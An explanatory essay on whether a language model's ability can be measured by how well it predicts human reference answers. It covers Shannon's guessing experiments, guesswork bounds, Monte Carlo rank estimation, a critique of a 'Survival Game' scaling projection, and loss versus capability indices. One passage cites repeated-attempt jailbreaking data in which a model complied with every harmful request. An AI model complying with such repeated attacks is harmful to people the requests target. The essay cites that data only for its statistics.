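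With 100 letters known, Shannon's bounds for English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 if all 27 symbols were equally likely. He warned of considerable sampling error because the figures came from 100 guessed letters. He reported that people usually did somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific work and poetry than on ordinary literary English, so the score depends on the kind of text as well as the guesser.

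Language models now do the guessing. In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) used Meta's LLaMA-7B to compress text and described the idea as nearly identical to Shannon's. In their example, a model is given "My first attempt at" and lists "reading", "writing", "driving" and "cooking" as likely next words. The actual next word, "writing", has rank 1 because they count ranks from zero. Its failure count in the Survival Game is also 1.

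They then stored the text as a list of such ranks, but storing it using the full probabilities took less space. On the first 100,000 tokens, the ranks took 1.05 bits per character and the probabilities 0.69, although some of that difference comes from the cruder compression program they used for the ranks. Over a million tokens, they estimated an upper bound on entropy of 0.709 bits per character. At about 4.6 characters per token, that is a perplexity of nearly 10, so the 1.5 in the calculation above was generous. A 400-token passage of their Wikipedia text would have a probability of around 10⁻³⁹³.

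Language models keep predicting text better as they get more context, even after thousands of characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models on English text. With 100 characters of context the results fell within Shannon's bounds, and on web pages they were still improving at about 10,000 characters. Scheibner and colleagues also found that as the context grows, the model becomes almost certain of a growing share of the next tokens. In the Survival Game, a longer human prefix should therefore generally lower the same model's failure counts, so a count taken after 1,000 words of a judge's opinion isn't comparable with one taken at the start of a short solution.

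### Guessing whole answers in order of probability

Working down a list of tokens without repeating a guess is like trying possible keys to break a code. Information theorists call the number of guesses "guesswork", and the theory applies to whole answers as well as single tokens. The best strategy is to guess in order of decreasing probability.

Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that even with this strategy the average number of guesses, E[G], satisfies

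E[G] ≥ ¼ × 2^H + 1

whenever the entropy H is at least 2 bits. The proof fixes the average number of guesses at some value A and looks for the distribution with the most entropy. This is the geometric distribution, in which each candidate is less probable than the last by a constant factor. Its entropy is at most log₂(A − 1) + 2, so the entropy of any other distribution with the same average is too, and rearranging gives the bound. If the entropy is 10 bits, for example, the average is at least 257 guesses. With 1,024 equally likely keys, which also have an entropy of 10 bits, it is 512.5.

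Entropy gives no useful upper bound on the average number of guesses. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.999 and another 999,999 answers share the remaining 0.001 equally. The entropy is only about 0.03 bits, but the average is 501 guesses, because once in a thousand times the guesser has to search through about half a million answers. In Massey's construction, the average can be as large as we like while the entropy shrinks towards zero.

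Counting failures reveals the few rare cases where a model fails disastrously. A model can have such failures and still do well on log-perplexity, the usual measure of prediction, because log-perplexity averages the logarithms of the probabilities.

For long texts, the two kinds of average differ greatly. Christiansen and Duffy (2012), in *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy*, proved that the average logarithm of the guess count grows in line with the entropy, under fairly general conditions. The average count itself grows faster. Suppose a model chooses every token from the same three options, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. For a 100-token text, a typical guess count is around 6 × 10²⁷, but a formula that Christiansen and Duffy cite puts the average at around 6 × 10³⁶, ignoring factors that change slowly with length. A small minority of very improbable texts makes the average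 about a billion times larger than the typical count.

Simple formulas based on entropy can give estimates that are too high or too low. Andersson (2014), in *Exact Probability Distribution versus Entropy*, calculated the average number of guesses for words made from a random ten-letter alphabet. The formula (2^H + 1)/2, which is exact when all words are equally likely, overestimated this average for words of up to ten letters and underestimated it for longer ones. At 20 letters, Massey's lower bound was too low by a factor of about ten.

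All these results assume that the hidden text is drawn from the same probabilities that the guesser uses. When a human wrote the reference, the results describe how hard it is to guess only to the extent that the model writes like that human.

### Estimating the rank of a whole text

The whole-answer version of a token rank is the number of complete answers that are more probable than the reference under the model. For a page of text there are too many to list, but a method from password research can estimate their number. *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (Dell'Amico and Filippone, 2015) estimates how many guesses an attacker would need to find a given password. The method draws n passwords at random from a model of how people choose them. Each drawn password that is more probable than the target adds 1/(n × its own probability) to the estimate, and the others add nothing.

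The same method would work with answers. Suppose the reference has a probability of 10⁻⁵, and four answers drawn from the model have probabilities of 0.01, 0.002, 0.001 and 10⁻⁷. The first three are more probable than the reference, and each adds 1/p to the total, where p is its probability. Dividing by the number of draws gives an estimate of (100 + 500 + 1,000)/4, or 400 answers ahead of the reference. The estimate is right on average because an answer with probability p turns up in a fraction p of the draws, so each answer ahead of the reference contributes an average of 1 per draw. In Dell'Amico and Filippone's tests on leaked passwords, 100 to 1,000 draws were enough to get the right order of magnitude, and 100,000 reduced the error to about 1%. Stanek's *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* later made the method slightly more precise. An evaluator would need only the probabilities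 of the drawn answers and wouldn't have to judge the answers themselves.

The reference's rank can be much lower than the number of failures to expect from a model that draws each attempt at random. In the example, a guesser working down the list would fail about 400 times before reaching the reference. A model drawing at random would fail 99,999 times on average, because it would often repeat its most probable answers. This average depends only on the reference's probability, while the rank also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over other answers. Dell'Amico and Filippone point out that a password with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵ could be the first guess in one model and the thousandth in another. With random draws, both models would fail 32,767 times on average.

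The rank is never larger than the random count, because an answer of rank r has a probability of at most 1/r. The random count is the more natural choice for an evaluation that claims to count attempts, because people who use a language model several times draw from it afresh each time. Even for passwords, listing candidates efficiently in order of probability was still an open problem when Dell'Amico and Filippone wrote.

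The estimate is also less reliable for long answers. In *Confident Monte Carlo*, Liu, Blocki and Bai describe a model in which the first password has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. About a thousand draws will almost certainly include nothing beyond the first 20 or so passwords, so every password further down gets the same estimate, whether it is 50th or millionth. With real passwords, Liu and colleagues found the method reasonable for up to about 10²⁰ guesses but demonstrably wrong in several cases beyond that. They also developed upper and lower bounds that hold with a chosen level of confidence.

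A 400-token proof with a perplexity of 1.5 is well outside that range. If the proof is typical of what the model writes, its rank is somewhere near 10⁷⁰ by Christiansen and Duffy's result. For a text that long, an evaluator would do better to calculate the expected random count from the reference likelihood, which requires no sampling.

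## What did the published tests find, and how far can they be trusted?

In February 2025, Zhan and colleagues reported that nearly every system they tested was at the Limited Level. The largest language models they tested had about 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models were strong for their size at the time, but the best systems of late 2026 are far more capable.

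| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | One classifier Limited, one Capable, one close to Autonomous |
| Naming the object in a photograph | Limited |
| Finding the photograph that fits a description | Limited, with decay rates of about 1.7 or less |
| Finding documents | Limited, but close to Capable on one easy set |
| Recommending products, films, games and places | Limited, with decay rates below 1 |
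| Writing short computer programs | Limited, approaching Capable |
| Competition mathematics | Limited, approaching Capable |
| School arithmetic | Limited, far from Capable |
| Multiple-choice questions with ten options | Limited, with decay rates below 1 |
| Short factual questions | Limited, far from Capable |
| Continuing articles, patents, legal texts and web pages | Limited |

The digit test was partly a check on the method. Zhan and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network on the same images, ten times each, and averaged the failure counts. The first two treat an image as a flat list of pixels, while the convolutional network detects local shapes and combines them. As expected, the convolutional network did best and the linear classifier worst. That counts in the measure's favour, although counting correct first answers would surely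 have given the same order.

Larger models generally came closer to the Capable Level, but the gains diminished with size. On factual questions, for example, models improved a lot between 0.5 and 16 billion parameters and much less after that. In coding, models of about 70 billion parameters had a few points of their distribution inside the Capable region and a long tail outside it. Zhan and colleagues remark that code is easier to predict than ordinary language because it has a clear structure. If so, part of the good coding result is due to the text rather than the models.

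### School sums and competition problems

The models did worse on primary-school sums than on competition mathematics. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction" and saw this as a significant difference between AI and human intelligence.

But the school sets score only a short number, given without working, while the competition set scores every token of the answer, which is usually a long worked solution. Many of those tokens are equals signs, closing brackets, stock phrases and numbers that the human author has just calculated.

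Suppose a model can tell that an answer is a whole number from 0 to 99 but can't calculate it without writing out the steps. If it ranks those 100 numbers first, in more or less random order, the right one is equally likely to be in any of the first 100 places. Large failure counts are then as common as small ones, and the decay rate in that range is zero. In a written solution, some positions have only two plausible tokens, others have ten, and a few have perhaps a hundred. Large counts are therefore rarer than small ones, and the decay rate is higher, even if the model understands the mathematics no better.

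This seems a much likelier explanation than a real weakness at addition. In ordinary tests, where models write out their working first, the school problems are easier than the competition problems. GSM8K, the English school set, comes with worked solutions, so an evaluator could easily check the explanation by scoring those token by token and scoring only the final answers of the competition problems. If this reversed the order of difficulty, the cause would be the kind of token scored.

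### Infinite averages from finite lists

A system at the Limited Level is supposed to have an infinite average failure count, but a question with ten options allows at most nine failures, so the average on such questions is always finite.

The decay rates below 1 that Zhan and colleagues report for multiple-choice questions are compatible with a model that usually finds the answer in one or two attempts. Suppose a model picks the right option first 70% of the time and otherwise fails one to nine times before finding it. With a decay rate of 1, two failures are half as common as one, three are a third as common, and so on, and the model averages about 0.95 failures per question. With a decay rate of zero, every number of failures from one to nine is equally common, and the average is 1.5.

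Rates below 1 are also mathematically possible only for a bounded distribution, which has a finite mean and variance. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) point out in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that without an upper limit on the quantity, an exponent of 1 or less would make the probabilities add up to infinity.

Zhan and colleagues know that their lists are finite, so they make what they call the Infinity Assumption. They compare it to treating the sun as infinitely far away, so that its rays are parallel. That works for sunlight because the distance to the sun is far larger than anything else in the calculation, but on a ten-option question the number treated as infinite is only nine.

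The Infinity Assumption causes problems even for long lists. Suppose a list has 100,000 candidates and the misses follow a power law with a decay rate of 1.7, starting from one failure. The average over the misses is then about 50 failures, compared with about 50,000 for blind guessing. By the assumption's own standard, 50 should count as finite because it is far below the number of failures expected from trying everything, yet a decay rate of 1.7 puts the system at the Limited Level.

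The same example contradicts Zhan and colleagues' claim that a document missing from the top of a search engine's list is likely to be near the end. With a decay rate of 1.7, about half of the misses have the right answer in second place, and 87% take ten failures or fewer. A typical miss is therefore close, although a few very bad ones dominate the average.

How the paper assigns levels is also somewhat ambiguous. In most of the tests, Zhan and colleagues plot the distribution against the curves x^(−2) and x^(−3) to see which region it falls in. Taken literally, this depends on the height of the points as well as the slope. If a digit classifier is right 99% of the time and its misses are spread evenly from one to nine failures, the probability at each of those counts is about 0.0011. All nine points lie below x^(−3), so the classifier is in the Autonomous region, but its decay rate is zero.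 For the projection to larger models, they used the fitted slope instead.

### Fitting a line between 10 and 100

Zhan and colleagues got that slope by fitting a power law to failure counts between 10 and 100. In that range, the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with R² values (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) very close to 1. Below 10, the distribution gets steeper as the count rises, and above 100 the points scatter.

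This range leaves out most of what a good language model does. The human's token is often the model's first choice, which gives a failure count of zero, and zero can't appear on a logarithmic axis. If a model went from predicting 60% of tokens at the first attempt to predicting 80%, and all its other counts became half as common, its decay rate would stay the same. Zhan and colleagues ignore easy cases on purpose, because they are interested in what happens when a system goes wrong. That is reasonable for self-driving cars, where a rare failure can kill someone. But the fit also leaves out the counts above 100, which determine whether a mean or variance is infinite.

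A high R² is weak evidence for a power law. Clauset and colleagues explain that other distributions can closely resemble a power law over many orders of magnitude and so give high R² values. A low R² can rule out a power law, but it rarely occurs in practice, whatever the true distribution.

One of their alternatives is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. With average logarithm μ and standard deviation σ, its slope on logarithmic axes at a count x is

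1 + (ln x − μ)/σ².

Clauset and colleagues used a lognormal distribution with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2 in their tests. Its slope is 1.5 at a count of 10 and 2.1 at a count of 100. A straight line fitted between those counts has a slope of about 1.8 and an R² of about 0.998, so an evaluator using Zhan and colleagues' method would place the system at the Limited Level. But the distribution has a finite mean (about 10) and a finite standard deviation (about 73), so by definition the system is at the Autonomous Level. The slope passes 3 only at a count of about 4,000.

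Nothing between 10 and 100 would reveal the mistake. Clauset and colleagues warn about extending a fitted curve far into the tail in this way, because curves that are indistinguishable within the data can lead to very different conclusions there.

Fitting a line to a histogram can also give the wrong exponent. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and fitting a line gave an estimate of 1.5. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.49. Zhan and colleagues probably avoided most of this error because they left out the sparse far end of the histogram, which causes much of it.

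Clauset and colleagues recommend estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, then checking whether artificial data drawn from the fitted power law deviate from it as much as the real data do. The last step is to compare the fit with alternatives such as the log-normal. They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, and ruled out the power law for some of them. The procedure would work well on language models, because a test on ordinary text produces a huge number of failure counts. With so much data, an exact power law would probably fail the second step, so the comparison with other distributions would be more useful.

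### Sandpiles or mixed difficulty?

Even if the counts follow a power law, more than one explanation is possible. Zhan and colleagues propose self-organised criticality, a physics theory about systems that settle into a state where a tiny disturbance can have effects of any size.

The standard example is a sandpile on a grid. Each node holds some sand, and when the amount passes a threshold, the sand topples onto the neighbouring nodes. Those nodes may topple in turn, so one added grain can cause an avalanche. Most avalanches are small and a few are huge, and their sizes roughly follow a power law.

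In Zhan and colleagues' analogy, the nodes are concepts. Changing a question slightly is like adding a grain, and the size of the avalanche is how much the correct answer changes. In their example, Fermat's Last Theorem, changing the exponent looks minor, but mathematicians proved some small cases early and took more than two centuries to prove the general one. They then suppose that an AI system remembers the answer to a similar question and searches outwards from it. The number of failures would depend on how far away the new answer is, and would therefore follow a power law. They conclude that current systems rely on memorisation and exploration and don't fully understand their tasks.

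The evidence for this explanation is that two curves look alike. Zhan and colleagues simulated sandpiles, but they didn't measure how far apart the answers to similar questions are, or whether that distance predicts failures. The language tests don't fit the explanation very well either, since each count comes from one position in a text rather than from a changed question.

The analogy also conflicts with the paper's own projection. Zhan and colleagues liken a larger model to a sandpile with more dimensions, because the exponent rose in their simulations from two dimensions to four. But the exponent can't keep rising. With many dimensions, falling sand rarely meets a node that has already toppled, so each toppling sets off others independently, one on average. The total number of topplings then has the same distribution as the number of rounds a gambler with one coin survives in a fair game,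 and the probability of a large total x falls as x^(−3/2). If model size worked like the dimension of a sandpile, no model could have a decay rate much above 1.5, yet some of the image models had rates of about 1.7.

The other explanation is the one by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which the power law comes from pooling problems of mixed difficulty and needs no sandpile. Their theorem implies a decay rate of b + 1 if the density of success chances p is close to cp^(b−1) near zero. To see why, start with a single problem, where the chance of exactly x failures is p(1 − p)^x. Averaging over the problems gives

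P(X = x) ≈ ∫ p(1 − p)^x × cp^(b−1) dp = c ∫ p^b (1 − p)^x dp.

When x is large, only small values of p matter, because the model will almost certainly have solved the easier problems by then. For small p, (1 − p)^x is close to e^(−px). Writing u for px turns the expression into

P(X = x) ≈ cx^(−(b+1)) ∫ u^b e^(−u) du.

The remaining integral runs from zero to infinity and doesn't depend on x, so the probability falls as x^(−(b+1)). Intuitively, the problems still unsolved after x failures are mostly those with p below about 1/x, which make up a share of all problems proportional to x^(−b). Each has roughly a 1/x chance of being solved on the next attempt, and multiplying that chance by the share gives x^(−(b+1)).

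If this explanation is right, the power law should disappear when a set has no very hard problems. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with data on jailbreaking, in which an attacker repeatedly tries to make a model comply with a harmful request. Most of the models showed a power law over the 159 requests. But Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, and the share of requests it had not yet complied with fell faster than any power law.

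It also gives a rough idea of how a real count of whole attempts would turn out. In Schaeffer and colleagues' chart for the Pythia models on competition mathematics, b lies between 0 and 0.6. If the power law continues beyond their data, the decay rate is between 1 and 1.6. The Pythia models, which are small and old, would then be at the Limited Level even in a test where someone checked every answer.

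The same mathematics can produce a power law in token ranks, even though they aren't repeated attempts. Suppose that at each position the model's first candidate has probability p, and each later candidate is 1 − p times as probable as the one before. If the probabilities are accurate, the human's token comes after x others with probability p(1 − p)^x, as before. p is small where the text could continue in many ways, such as before a surname. A mixture of predictable and open positions can therefore give a power law, with a decay rate that depends on how common the very open positions are.

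Real candidate lists don't shrink so neatly. But the mixed-difficulty explanation needs far fewer assumptions than the sandpile explanation, and it implies nothing about whether a system understands its task. It also suggests that the decay rate may have a ceiling. Even a perfect predictor can't know which surname a novelist will choose, so if human text has enough positions like this, no model, however large, will reach a decay rate of 3 on it.

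### From 72 billion parameters to 10²⁶

The paper's most striking claim is about how large a model would have to be to reach the Autonomous Level. Zhan and colleagues started with the fitted decay rates of the Qwen2.5 models, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They plotted decay rate against model size, with both on logarithmic scales, and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on such a plot means that

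α = cN^β,

where N is the number of parameters and c and β are constants. They then extended the line until α reached 3.

To convert model sizes into dates, they assumed that the largest trainable model had a trillion parameters and that this limit would double every 18 months, following Moore's Law. A model with 10¹⁸ parameters is a million times larger, so reaching it would take about 20 doublings, or 30 years.

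| Kind of text | Parameters needed | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law and coding | about 10¹⁸ | 30 years |
| Factual questions, patents, medical and academic papers | about 10²¹ | 40 years |
| General text from the internet | about 10²⁶ | 70 years |

Zhan and colleagues calculated that just holding the largest of these models in memory would take 5 × 10¹⁵ Nvidia H100 chips, worth 40 million times the market value of Apple.

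The models used to fit the line differ in size by a factor of 144. Even the smallest target, 10¹⁸ parameters, is about 14 million times larger than the largest of these models, and 10²⁶ is about 10¹⁵ times larger. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies any small error in the slope. Suppose, with invented figures, that the decay rate on general text is 1.36 for the smallest model and 1.50 for the largest. The line then reaches 3 at about 10²⁶ parameters. If the smallest model's rate were 1.33 instead, the line would reach 3 at between 10²³ and 10²⁴, and if it were 1.385, at nearly 10³⁰. On Zhan and colleagues' assumptions about hardware, these low and high estimates are about 30 years apart, and the choice of fitting range alone could easily shift a decay rate by 0.03.

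Zhan and colleagues also noticed that the points don't quite lie on a straight line. They come closest for coding and factual questions. In the other tasks the curve bends downwards as models get larger, and if that continued, the line would "seriously overestimate" larger models. They kept the straight line and called this optimistic. They suggested that the training methods and data of the time were holding large models back, and that better methods and data might bring those models back to the line. They also observed that newer models tended to do better.

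That may be right, but the curve would also bend if the models were approaching the limit of how predictable human text is. In that case it would level off before reaching 3, and the 10²⁶ estimate would be meaningless. Measurements of a few models from one family aren't enough to distinguish the two possibilities.

### The projection at the end of 2026

The projection has turned out to be a poor forecast of what AI would be able to do. Zhan and colleagues described solving human tasks with current AI technology as "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and projected that the necessary model, with 10¹⁸ parameters, was 30 years away. Less than two years later, without such a model, AI systems solve research problems in mathematics, such as the heat-equation problem in First Proof's second round, and do a large share of professional programming.

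AI's success at mathematics doesn't strictly refute the projection, though, because the projection is about a decay rate on human-written text. A model can prove a theorem its own way and still rank the human author's next word 50th. The newer systems also gained much of their ability from training on problems with checkable answers and from reasoning at length before they answer. Neither necessarily makes a model better at guessing a person's wording, and Zhan and colleagues' procedure gives the model no chance to reason. Models have also become better at predicting text, which has presumably raised their decay rates, but possibly not by much.

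There doesn't seem to be a published replication that would settle the matter. Zhan and colleagues have released their code, so repeating the language tests on a recent model with public weights would be fairly easy. Testing the strongest commercial models would be much harder for anyone outside the companies that sell them, because the procedure needs a score for every token in the vocabulary and those companies usually reveal only the top few scores, if any.

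## Does the predictability of a reference answer track real ability?

When researchers can measure problem-solving ability separately, they can compare it with how well a model predicts human answers. Models that predict human text better usually solve more problems. But models with nearly the same prediction score can differ widely in ability, and the score is a poor guide to whether a particular model can solve a particular problem.

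### Resembling the reference and passing the tests

Code is a good place to start because unit tests show whether an attempt works. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests. They scored correct and incorrect Codex solutions to four of the problems by BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with a reference. The two groups' scores overlapped so much that a high score was weak evidence that a program worked.

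An answer's textual similarity to the reference doesn't reliably show whether it is correct. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the reference goes through the list with a "greater than" comparison. Reversing the comparison changes almost none of the text but makes the program return the smallest number. A one-line answer that calls Python's built-in `max` function is correct but shares almost no text with the reference.

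The Codex result shows that an evaluator who finds exact matching too strict can't simply accept any code that looks similar enough to the reference. It doesn't directly refute the use of reference likelihood as a measure of ability, because BLEU compares a finished attempt with the reference, while the likelihood is the probability that the model would write the reference.

A proper comparison needs the model's real chance of success, p, even on problems where that chance is tiny. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes a way to measure it, PassUntil. A program checks each attempt as soon as the model has written it, and sampling stops once r attempts have passed. If that takes K attempts, the probability of the result is proportional to

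p^r (1 − p)^(K−r),

which is highest when p = r/K. In practice r is only 1 or 2, to save computation.

When r is 1, K − 1 is the failure count X, so PassUntil is in effect the original Survival Game with a program checking the answers. But one count per problem gives only a rough estimate. If p is 0.001, 1/K averages about 0.0069, which is seven times too high, because an occasional early success produces a huge estimate. When r is 2, the estimate 1/(K − 1) is right on average, but it takes twice as many attempts. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random among four options still passes a quarter of the time.

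An evaluator who has measured p this way can also compute the likelihood the model assigns to the reference solution. Dividing p by that likelihood gives k, the ratio that must stay fixed under the Scale-Invariance Assumption. Anyone with an open-weights model could therefore use code problems to test this assumption, which Zhan and colleagues left unverified, except on problems where p is too small to measure by sampling.

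### Why a long reference hides the pass rate

The reference likelihood is ps, where s is the reference share. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln(ps) = −ln p − ln s.

The p term reflects the model's ability, and the s term reflects how closely its acceptable answers follow the human author's wording. The s term is far larger in a long answer.

Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.4 on a 400-token solution, for a total log loss of 160. Training then doubles the model's chance of solving the problem and changes nothing else. The total falls by ln 2, or 0.69, and the log-perplexity falls from 0.4 to about 0.398. If the model also became half as likely to write "Assume" at the one place where the reference uses it, the total would return to 160.

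So the likelihood of a long reference contains almost no direct information about the pass rate. Where predictability and ability go together, it must be mostly because they have common causes, such as a larger network or better training data, which tend to improve both. These common causes can be enough to rank models on average, because every model is scored on the same references and much of the wording term cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. Far less of it cancels when we compare two problems, because they have different references by different people.

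### Loss and benchmark scores

Researchers usually compare models by log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction and not success at a task.

Still, a language model's loss does track its performance on tasks. Du (2024) compared the loss of language models during pretraining, when they learn to predict a large body of text, with their results on 12 datasets covering different tasks, languages and answer formats. The loss predicted the results regardless of model size or the amount of data, and the same held for two other families of models, LLaMA and Pythia.

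On some tasks, however, models did no better than random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even while they improved at other tasks. An evaluator who relied on the loss as it fell towards that threshold would have reported steady progress on a task where there was none. Du's comparison also used the loss on general text, not the probability of reference answers to the 12 sets of questions, so it supports the idea behind Zhan and colleagues' method more than the method itself.

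The choice of text also matters. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts 546 kinds of English text and code, because a good fit to one kind doesn't guarantee a good fit to another. In a reference test, a model's score on judges' opinions could improve just because its developers bought more court records.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be the wrong basis for choosing between models. The proof uses the continuity of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Continuity means that a small change to a long input can only slightly change the model's output.

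Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a failure at the one token that matters. If a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each of 999 tokens but only 0.001 to the token with the answer, its log-perplexity is still nearly perfect, at about 0.008.

Confidence can also distort a comparison. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at 95% of positions and 0.0001 at the other 5%, while a second gives it 0.8 at 85% of positions and 0.2 at the other 15%. The first model's top choice is right more often, but its average loss is higher, at 0.47 compared with 0.43. An evaluator choosing by loss would pick the less accurate model, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

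### Scoring small models on gold answers

Developers have found reference answers useful for a narrower purpose, deciding how to train a model. They test many data mixtures on small models before paying to train a large one. But small models fail nearly every difficult problem, so pass rates barely distinguish them. On a benchmark of 1,000 problems, a model that solves 2% has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, so the difference between it and a model that solves 2.5% could easily be due to chance.

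The alternative is to measure how well each small model predicts the benchmark's reference answers, known in the field as gold answers. Even when a model fails every problem, some of its wrong answers are less wrong than others, and the score averages over many thousands of tokens instead of counting 20 successes.

These scores are usually given in bits per byte, which is the sum of −log₂ of the token probabilities divided by the length of the text in bytes. Log-perplexity is averaged per token, so it isn't suitable for comparing models with different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and its average loss is 0.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), for a total of 225 nats. If another model's tokenizer splits the file into 230 tokens and the model predicts the whole file equally well, its average loss is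 225/230, or 0.98 nats, which looks worse. Both models score about 0.32 bits per byte.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined how far developers can trust such small experiments. Signal is how clearly a benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and noise is how much a model's score varies between training steps. Benchmarks with a high ratio of signal to noise were more reliable for predicting which of two small models would do better at a larger scale. Replacing accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answer often raised that ratio, notably on mathematics and code. The Allen Institute for AI, where several of the researchers worked, then used bits per byte on reference answers to guide small-scale experiments for OLMo 3, its 2025 family of open models.

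Reference answers are probably most useful as a measure when a developer compares its own candidate models. The candidates have similar architectures and predict the same references, and the developer only wants to know which is better. Even then, a steadier score isn't always more accurate. A data mixture with many worked solutions in the benchmark's style would lower the bits per byte by teaching models that style, and the developer might mistake this for mathematical progress.

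### OpenAI's own code as the reference

The most prominent use of predictability as a measure of ability came in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that training a model to predict text is the same as training a compressor, and that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence this produces. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt perplexity as a measure they could compare and use in shared safety standards.

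The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored the base models, as they were after pretraining, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The code is in effect one very long reference answer, and no model has to write a working program.

Raschka was fascinated by how well the figures track the models' apparent performance in practice. The match is much worse over shorter periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the recorded figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are nearly three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

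Anthropic's chief science officer made the same objection with figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In that later stage, models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists Kaplan's examples from OpenAI, with scores on a capability index, AECI:

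| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss, yet o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal losses, but oaoage gives them scores of 130, 133 and 140.

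Counting attempts would magnify the mistake. Over 400 tokens, a difference in loss of 0.026 per token adds up to 10.4, and e^10.4 is about 33,000. o3's base model would need about 33,000 times as many attempts as the GPT-4.5 base model to reproduce a typical 400-token piece of OpenAI's code, even though o3 is the more capable model.

### The break in early 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noticed that the loss had begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR's range runs from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår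 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The probability of a typical 400-token passage as a whole rose by a factor of about 6,600 each year at the earlier pace and about 10²⁷ at the later pace.

OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat during years of large gains in ability, then began to fall much faster. If predictability tracked ability closely, measured ability should have sped up at about the same time. Techkoll reports no matching change in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index, both of which combine results from many tests.

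Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR have offered a hypothesis to explain this. As Techkoll describes it, models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. Improving that skill can raise test scores while hardly changing the loss. The capability indices let models use as many tokens as are useful, whereas a loss measurement allows no reasoning. OpenAI's models may have combined skill at predicting text and skill at using extra tokens in different proportions at different times.

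This seems right in outline, and it fits the poor results on school arithmetic in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

The break may also have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain both the flat stretch and the sudden drop, and it would mean the record partly reflects one company's difficulties. Techkoll notes that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years before.

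The measurements also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. An uncorrected shift of about 0.08, as in the 1,000-byte example, would cancel more than three years of progress at 0.022 a year. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

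### How much ability changes at a fixed loss

The most direct estimate of the gap between prediction and ability comes from open-weight models, whose loss anyone can measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for the tokenizer, on text that appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised it. Ivanov then used a linear formula to predict the finished model's Epoch Capabilities Index from that log-perplexity and the release date.

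The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the index, but part of that fit came from the release date rather than perplexity. With the base models' perplexity held fixed, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained over the same period.

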